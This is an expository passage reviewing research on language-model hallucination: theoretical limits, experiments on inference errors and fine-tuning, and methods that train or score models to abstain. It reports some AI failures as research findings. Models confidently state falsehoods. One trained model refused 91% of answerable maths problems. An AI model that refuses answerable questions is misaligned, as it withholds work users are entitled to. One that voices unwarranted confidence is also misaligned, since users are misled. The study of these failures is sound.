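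Every collection with a minimum rate is uncountable, so no numbered list could include all its languages. For any collection whose languages can be listed, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator makes only a finite number of mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues note that the languages definable by a grammar or a computer program can be listed. So these minimum rates don't apply if the truth follows some rule that a program could express and the generator has a list of the possible rules, but they can apply if the facts need not follow any rule, as with the birthdays.

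Breadth can also require fewer mistakes than Kalavasis and colleagues' result might suggest. Panigrahi and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei designed a generator that, for any list of candidates, makes a finite number of mistakes and, over time, outputs at least half of the language. No generator can guarantee more than half, because statements that the adversary reveals first don't count. Kleinberg and Wei count everything the generator ever outputs, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues require it to settle on a complete range.

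For uncountable collections, allowing more hallucination doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection for which a generator can stop hallucinating but can't be guaranteed to produce more than a vanishing share of the language. Allowing unlimited hallucination doesn't improve this guarantee.

### When nearly everything new is false

*Innovation* replaces the calibration condition in Kalai and Vempala's theorem with a simpler one. A model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If everything in the training data is true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, since any falsehood it produces is new. The paper proves that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate if, as Kalai and Vempala assumed, true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

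Under these assumptions, a model that keeps making new statements can't avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. The theorem also sets a minimum hallucination rate that depends on how often the model makes new statements. This minimum does not depend on the size of the training set, so collecting more data is not enough to remove the errors. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier minimum fell as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that a large enough training set would eliminate hallucination.

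Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out generalization. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, by contrast, every correct output is new, and the generator can eventually stop making mistakes because the examples narrow down the possible languages. New statements are nearly always false only when they concern arbitrary facts.

### Assumptions that a deployed system can drop

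Declining to answer does not count as success in any of these theorems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times, and their argument concerns the first question it answers that was not in its training data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator must produce something at every step, but a chatbot can abstain. If it can identify the questions its training has not settled, it loses breadth only on those questions.

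A chatbot can also look things up. Xu and colleagues consider models that learn about the truth only from examples of questions and answers. They write that their theorem for individual models is "inapplicable" if the model has another source, such as a database or search engine, though they leave open how well this works for real tasks. Such a source helps only if it contains the fact and the model uses it correctly.

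The conflict between validity and breadth depends on a third assumption, that the generator receives only valid statements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for any list of candidates, a generator can achieve both if it also receives invalid statements labelled as such. Gold's method is to choose the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. If someone labels 15 "invalid", the generator can reject "multiples of 3" at once. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training could supply such labels by marking which of a model's answers are wrong. Their theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually receives a correct label, which no team of raters could provide.

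Such labels are much more useful for rules than for arbitrary facts. Rejecting 15 shows that infinitely many other numbers are invalid, including 39 and 51. Telling DeepSeek-V3 that Kalai was not born on 3 July leaves 364 possible dates and gives it no information about anyone else's birthday.

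## Whether models err by the process with which they infer

In an imagined game, a generator that uses the rule "multiples of 3" produces both its true and its false numbers by that rule. The argument's third premise is that real language models also make errors through the process they use to generalize, and testing this requires experiments on trained models.

### The same leap, right and wrong

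Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, ran the most direct test. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from separate training texts to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. If it then says that Raul speaks French, it is probably right. Now suppose it had learned that Alice codes in Java, a programming language, instead of that she speaks French. If it says that Raul codes in Java, it has made the same leap, but living in Paris doesn't make anyone use Java. (In both cases Paris links the two people, much as the toy truck linked the man and the boy in the experiments on associative inference.)

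Huang and colleagues further trained five open models on texts about invented people. In one version, the texts gave everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of them, and each city was paired with the language really spoken there. The researchers then tested whether the models would give the matching language for everyone else. In another version, they shuffled the languages, so that Paris might be paired with Japanese. The remaining versions paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music.

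For each question, the researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. If a model knew that the answer was one of the five languages but had to guess which, the expected answer would have an average rank of 2.

| Average rank of the expected answer | City, real language | City, shuffled language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
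|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models all inferred the real languages almost perfectly. They also learned most of the baseless links, though much less reliably, and sometimes from only four people per pair. Three of the twenty averages for these links were no better than guessing, and several others were only slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real languages were easier because they agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining.

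It is debatable whether the model was wrong to infer that Raul codes in Java. Every Parisian whose programming language appeared in the training texts used Java, so a person with no other information might also guess Java for him. The model's error was treating a coincidence among a few people as a rule, and texts about Parisians who code in Python would presumably have weakened the link. The experiment supports the third premise for pattern-based errors, because the same training led to both good and bad inferences. It doesn't explain invented birthdays, because the models have no pattern from which to infer them.

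### Why a small network makes the leap

Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer to explain how a few examples can be enough. An attention layer brings together information from different words in a text. Its contribution to a prediction depends on the product of two grids of numbers, the value matrix and the output matrix. The researchers trained one version with two separate matrices ("factorized" weights) and another with a single matrix in place of their product. Both versions can represent exactly the same answers, and both learned the training facts perfectly, but only the factorized version inferred the missing facts. The single-matrix version did not favour any of the possible answers.

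The difference comes from how training chooses among the many settings that fit the same facts. A small table of scores shows the idea:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | *x* |

The training facts fix three of the scores but not *x*. With a single matrix, training favours the settings with the smallest sum of squares. Here that sum is 3 + *x*², which is smallest when *x* is 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's language.

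With factorized weights, training favours a small nuclear norm, which tends to be lower when a few shared patterns can describe the whole table. For this table it equals √(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|), which is about 2.24 when *x* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when *x* is 1. Raul's column then matches Alice's, and a single pattern, that of a French-speaking Parisian, describes both.

For the full problem, Huang and colleagues proved that the expected answer beats every other answer by a margin of at least

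min(√(*m*_train/*m*_test), 1)

Here *m*_train is the number of people in each group for whom the network learned both facts, and *m*_test is the number for whom it learned only the first. The facts in the training data have a margin of at least 1. In the experiment, each group had one person with both facts and three with only the first, so the minimum margin for the inferred facts was √(1/3), or about 0.58. A single example is enough to make the margin positive. The formula doesn't depend on whether one fact causes the other, so replacing "speaks French" with "codes in Java" wouldn't change the margin.

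This is the best evidence for the third premise, because the network with a single matrix avoids the false inference about Java only by never making the true one about French. But the proof for factorized weights covers one simplified layer with fixed attention. A large model has many layers and has also learned much about cities and programming languages that could stop it from making the false inference.

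### Familiar patterns that override rarer facts

Models don't always use the information they have learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe errors in which a model neglects some of the conditions in a question in favour of others. The question about the feathers and the lead may be an example. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens even when all the training text is true, because the model mixes parts of several true statements. They attribute it partly to imbalance in the training data and interpret it as over-generalization of the dominant pattern.

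*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that these errors become more common as the dominant knowledge becomes more popular or longer relative to the rarer knowledge. Generalization improves with the same two factors, as expected if it and the errors share a cause. Larger models also make more of these errors, although they recall more obscure facts. Adding parameters may therefore reduce unsupported guesses while making some pattern-based errors worse. Still, Zhang and colleagues reduced the errors by 11% to 39% without further training by changing how the model selects each word.

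Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models make such errors about facts they know. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. In a simple example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. They also asked each model about the deciding facts separately.

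Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 10.3% of the time, and in just over half of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the researchers included profiles of both scientists in the question, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

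More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it hardly helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. So at least some of these errors can be avoided without giving the model new facts.

Models can even overlook a condition that is obvious from the question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday problems of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

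Hu and colleagues explain both sets of errors by how often associations occur in the training data. Their theorem shows that a common association can outweigh the correct one, but in its basic form it assumes that the question doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also tested a simple version of the explanation, that models prefer famous names. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. (Models probably know more about famous scientists, which would help to rule them out.)

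Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the models' training data. Their results are good evidence that models fail to use facts they have, but much weaker evidence about why.

### New facts that disturb old ones

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples such as questions and answers, can also cause errors about facts a model knows. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinate more as the share of unfamiliar facts in these examples increases. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues investigated the cause by training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then testing it on other facts it had known before this training.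 Its accuracy on these rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When it was trained only on facts it already knew, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Another is that new facts take up storage used for old ones. Kaplan and colleagues suspected instead that learning about a new name changes how the model represents similar names. To test this, they taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

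After the model learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points. When the names were codes, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, even with a million places. The model learned the same number of facts and gave the same kind of answers in both cases, so neither a shortage of storage nor a habit of answering explains the difference. With 10,000 places, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes. Names that mixed the two caused losses in between, and the losses were smaller when more of the name was code.

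Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" in answer to a question about Milan changes by roughly

*η* × *a* × *ρ*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of each training step, *a* measures how strongly the step favours "Greece", and *ρ* measures how similar the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are. For a code, *ρ* is small because the code has little in common with "Milan". Similar representations can presumably also help a model apply what it learns about one thing to others like it, so these results fit the idea that generalization and error have a common source.

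But most of the damage was avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model before it learned the new facts, then penalized the model during further training when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. Self-distillation, as this method is called, reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. It also worked on ordinary instruction data, where the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7 and the model followed instructions slightly better than after standard training.

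Kaplan and colleagues conclude that these errors are "not an inevitable cost of factual learning". But they did not test whether the model could still draw conclusions from the new facts, as Huang and colleagues' models did about the languages, so we don't know whether self-distillation preserves this kind of inference or removes some of it along with the errors.

Fine-tuning also affects how a model responds to questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. If those examples all contain confident answers, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

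### A signal of familiarity

To decline such questions, a model needs some indication of whether it has the information to answer them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how internal signals affect one another in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. When a familiar name activates signals for "known entities", those signals suppress the refusal, so the model answers. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often happen when this suppression misfires. For example, a scientist's name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model has no information about any paper she wrote, so it invents one.

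Other researchers found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. By changing them, they could make the model refuse questions about familiar things or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They had identified the signals in the base model, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to use signals of familiarity that were already in the base model.

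A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports tests in other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet changing the familiarity signals still affected its behaviour in the same way. So the signals seem to indicate that the model recognizes a name, not that its answer is correct.

This is a separate step that can prevent a false answer, as source monitoring can in people, but it is crude. It should work best for completely unfamiliar names and is much less useful when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for a well-published computer scientist. Schnider's patients had a similar problem with pictures that were familiar only from an earlier run.

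Familiarity doesn't help detect errors either when a model knows both candidates, as in many of Hu and colleagues' questions. They tried to detect an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's errors on these questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, three methods that used the model's internal activity scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and methods based on its uncertainty scored no higher than 0.58. A checker that compared the answer with profiles of both scientists scored 0.99, so the errors were easy to detect with the right evidence.

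### The word lists, given to models

If models and people err for the same reason, one might expect models to accept the word "sleep" after a list about sleep that omits it. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested three models on eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six others on twelve similar lists, with thirty versions of the instructions. The table compares the models with the healthy people in Schacter and colleagues' study of amnesia.

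| Share of words called "old" | Missing words | Other words not on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people (Schacter and colleagues) | 86% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | 11% | 5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B (de Langis and colleagues) | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 0% | 0% |

The other two models Cao and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every missing word. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as consistent with the human effect, but its error rate was only six points higher for missing words than for other words. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2 made many errors, but no more for the missing words than for the rest, so the themes of the lists don't explain its errors. Only the smaller Gemma model showed a clear effect of theme, and the effect was far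 weaker than in people.

A much simpler system makes the error far more often. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model, which converts each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Their program called a word "old" if its numbers were close enough to those of the studied words. With a threshold that excluded all unrelated words, it accepted the missing word for 58% of the lists. The paper compares this with a human rate of about 55%, but that is Roediger and McDermott's figure for recall. Their students accepted more of the missing words in a recognition test, which is closer to the program's task.

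In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues prove that stricter thresholds can't always solve the problem. Suppose the numbers for "sleep" are a weighted average of those for "bed", "rest" and the other studied words. If a word's score depends linearly on its numbers, the score for "sleep" is the same weighted average of the studied words' scores, so it can't be lower than all of them. Any threshold low enough to accept every studied word therefore also accepts "sleep".

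The proof applies only to systems that judge by similarity of meaning. A language model with the list in its prompt can look for the exact word, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected the missing word for all 24 lists. Barman and colleagues, who have a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs, regard this as a workaround that fails when the prompt contains too much. In another of their tests, the same model almost always found a fact among fewer than 100 similar ones but hardly ever among 200 or more.

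They suggest that people do worse on the word lists because they have no exact record to consult, and their source monitoring relies on the same memories that cause the confusion. This is plausible, but comparing people with models can't confirm it. It would explain why we can learn so little about hallucination from the models' low error rates. In all these tests the lists were in the prompt, whereas a chatbot that invents a birthday relies on what its weights retain from training. A fairer test would train a model on the lists and later ask about them without including them in the prompt.

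Having the text in the prompt doesn't prevent every error of this kind. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists that paired invented objects and locations, then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. When each item appeared in only one pair, the model wrongly accepted 17% of new combinations of items from the list. When each appeared in twenty pairs, it accepted 53%. It recognized at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases. People also make more errors in such tasks when each item appears in more pairs. In one experiment, their error rate rose from 9% with one pair per item to 22% with four.

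Like the brown couch in the man's scene, these errors are false combinations of real parts. Cao and colleagues point out that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism, since different models of memory can produce the same pattern. Their results also differ from one standard theory of human memory, which predicts that extra associations weaken recognition of the real pairs. In GPT-4.1, the extra associations instead made the false pairs seem more familiar.

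### Where the comparison with people breaks

A language model has no separate store of individual events like the one the hippocampus provides in people. Its prompt preserves exact words, but only temporarily. Training on a text changes connection strengths that the model also uses for every other text, and leaves no copy of the text to consult afterwards. A developer can attach a database, but it isn't part of how the model learns.

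Training doesn't record where a fact came from, either. People can often work this out from clues such as the sound of a voice, but a model that says Raul speaks French probably has much less to indicate whether it read this or inferred it. The known-entity signals are a poor substitute because they show at most that Raul's name is familiar.

Models also learn from far more text than any person could read. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in 80 years, or roughly 21 gigabytes. The eight-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on over 300 times as much text. More text gives a model more chances to learn facts that recur. But if overshadowing depends on how common one piece of knowledge is relative to another, adding text with the same imbalance won't remove it.

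The errors also concern different things. Carpenter and Schacter's participants confused two scenes they had looked at, while a chatbot that gets a scientist's career wrong is describing events it never witnessed. Some of the model's errors are therefore easier to correct. A witness to an unrecorded event has no exact record to check, but developers can often put the relevant document in a model's prompt, as Hu and colleagues did with the scientists' profiles.

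## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A model can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, even when no document settles the question. The argument's fourth premise, that no training can remove the errors, is therefore true only if developers cannot train a model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have mostly rewarded models for guessing instead.

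### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while one that abstains earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training methods and to decide which models to release. A method that makes a model more cautious will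 usually lower the model's score, even if it removes far more wrong answers than right ones.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Some school examinations solved this problem long ago by subtracting points for wrong answers, as India's JEE does and the American SAT once did. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, an examiner can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

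*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

If the threshold *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) An examiner can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

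This rule limits errors but does not eliminate them. A calibrated model that answers questions when it is 90% sure will get one in ten of those questions wrong. Raising *t* to 0.99 makes the penalty 99, and the model would have to withhold even answers it was 98% sure of. The rule also depends on the model's ability to estimate its own chance of being right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

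The right penalty for an error depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model can't set the right level of caution without information about the penalty, so they propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring in the question itself. If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

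They tested the idea in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four models that were then among the strongest. They also tried to reduce hallucination with a simple check: a model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and says "I don't know" if they disagree. The table shows the results of this check when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

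| | Right: without → with the check | Wrong: without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for each right answer it lost. For the students who had studied printed words, a stricter standard would have removed only about one wrong answer for each right answer lost. But a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using the check.

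With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at each penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the check raised scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalizing errors was enough to favour the check.

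Stating the penalty mainly changed how the models behaved. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question explained the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still not cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

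### Fewer errors at nearly the same accuracy

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues used two smaller OpenAI models to show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it hallucinates. They later repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, with and without telling the models that there was no penalty for errors.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
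| 2025: GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2026: o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026: GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, told that errors cost nothing: o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026, told that errors cost nothing: GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 figures, the newer model made about a third as many errors and gave only two fewer right answers per hundred questions. The gap in right answers was larger in the 2026 test, at 4.6 points.

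In the last row, where GPT-5-mini had no reason to abstain, the share of questions it answered rose by 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when the question didn't mention scoring. So it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, although it also skipped some it would have got right. It was still too confident, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference.

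### Rewarding abstention in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a model abstains in one response and answers wrongly in another. If both earn −1, training favours neither, but if abstaining earns 0, training makes abstaining more likely. When one of the responses is correct, it earns more than abstaining, so training favours the correct answer.

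Wei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions from the CRAG dataset and gave it retrieved documents that might contain the answers. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2, which gives the thresholds in the table.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
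|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining halved the errors compared with right-or-wrong training, but reduced right answers by 3.7 points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% was much less favorable, because it reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

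Rewarding abstention led to a greater loss of right answers when models had to rely on memory. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without documents, trained with answers scored only as right or wrong, averaged 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong across four sets of questions. With training that rewarded abstention, wrong answers fell to 12.9%, but right answers also fell by about a third, to 18.6%.

Such training can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose abstaining earns 0.4, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the model can solve only 10% of the problems. Trying earns it 0.1 on average, less than abstaining, so training pushes it to abstain even on problems it could have learned to solve. Once it abstains nearly every time, it produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training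 Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw it happen to a small Qwen model when abstaining earned 0.4.

Their solution is to maximize a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) log *p*_right + *c* log(1 − *p*_wrong)

Here *c* is the reward for abstaining, and *p*_right and *p*_wrong are the model's probabilities of giving a right or a wrong answer. Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems even when it rarely succeeds. The small model then answered 21% of its training problems correctly and abstained on 58%. But the new formula does not quite reproduce the threshold rule. If *c* is 0.75 and a model has a fixed 60% chance of answering a problem correctly, it scores best by answering five times in eight, whereas the simple penalty would make it abstain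 every time.

Arora and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about caution, ranging from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model abstained on at least 73% of the problems, and it would otherwise have got nearly all of those wrong. In the game Minesweeper, where a careless move ends the game, rewarding safe play during training even increased wins, from 67.4% to 77.4%.

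*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with penalties that depended on a stated threshold, but the benefits varied too much across three training runs to be conclusive. They point out one obstacle, the reverse of the abstention trap. If a model never abstains in its responses to a question, a higher penalty doesn't favour any response over the others, so it doesn't push the model towards abstaining.

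### Caution on unfamiliar subjects

A model has to decide whether to abstain on questions it never saw in training, so abstention must itself generalize. The model can therefore abstain when it could have answered, or give an answer when it should have said it did not know.

Wei and colleagues found that teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain too often. For comparison, they tested R-Tuning, an older method that picks out training questions a model gets wrong on every attempt (256 in this case) and teaches it to answer them with "I don't know". After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. It had generalized abstaining to problems where it wasn't appropriate, much as a pattern-based error extends a rule too far.

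Their own method did no such damage, and the model still solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems. But it abstained on only 2.7% and got the other 12.7% wrong, so little of its learned tendency to abstain carried over to mathematics.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to decide when the model should abstain. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one classifier rejected 91% of the answerable questions in a new dataset. Another caught only 8% of the questions that lacked enough information to answer. Classifiers for a larger model transferred better to new datasets, but on one they still did worse than giving the model the option to abstain.

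A separate checker had mixed results for Terven and colleagues too. They trained a copy of their model on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong, and released an answer only if the checker's confidence that it was right exceeded 65% in one test and 85% in another. On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used to train the checker, the system answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. When it had used the original model's own confidence, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, about 34% of the answers that passed the 85% threshold were wrong, when at most 15% should have been. The average score on NQ-Open was slightly below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Automatic grading had marked some right answers wrong, but correcting a sample of these did not bring the score above zero.

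Models also need to abstain for different reasons, and learning to abstain for one may not teach them to abstain for another. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from factual questions, for instance by asking "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming Geronimo. Five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer these questions only 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they rarely mentioned that anything was missing. About three quarters of their wrong answers, across the complete and incomplete questions, expressed no doubt.

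Later training can also weaken abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning can do this, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a finding from the same benchmark, AbstentionBench, that training in reasoning makes abstention worse.

Other results are more encouraging. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions cover subjects such as history and medicine. A model's score falls when it answers an unanswerable question or declines an answerable one. Their model scored 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one, while a standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with three billion parameters learned to decline unanswerable questions better in most of eight domains without becoming less accurate on answerable ones.

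Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the reward falls by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore loses the least reward, on average, by stating 60% confidence. This training improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of questions, and accuracy stayed high.

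Training a model to say it does not know can therefore carry over to new questions, but not reliably, and the effect probably depends on how much the model knows about the subject. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough. The signals of familiarity inside models are also less reliable when a model has only partial knowledge.

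### Detecting falsehoods from true examples alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a model's errors may be hard to detect. It adapts Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game by replacing the generator with a detector, which sees the true examples and can check whether a language model can produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. The paper proves that this is possible only for lists of candidate sets on which a player can win Gold's game of naming the true set, which rules out most lists of interest.

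The adversary can use the same trick with the integers as in Gold's game. Suppose the language model can produce any integer. The adversary counts up from 0 until the detector flags the model as hallucinating, which it must eventually do because the true set might start at 0. The adversary then does the same from −1, from −2 and so on. In the end it has revealed every integer, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has flagged it infinitely often.

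Examples labelled as false remove the difficulty for every list. The detector can classify the model as truthful until it receives a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. If the model can produce any falsehood, such a statement will eventually appear. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback, and the methods that penalize wrong answers also provide such labels. But the guarantee requires a label for every statement, the same impractical condition as in Kalavasis and colleagues' result.

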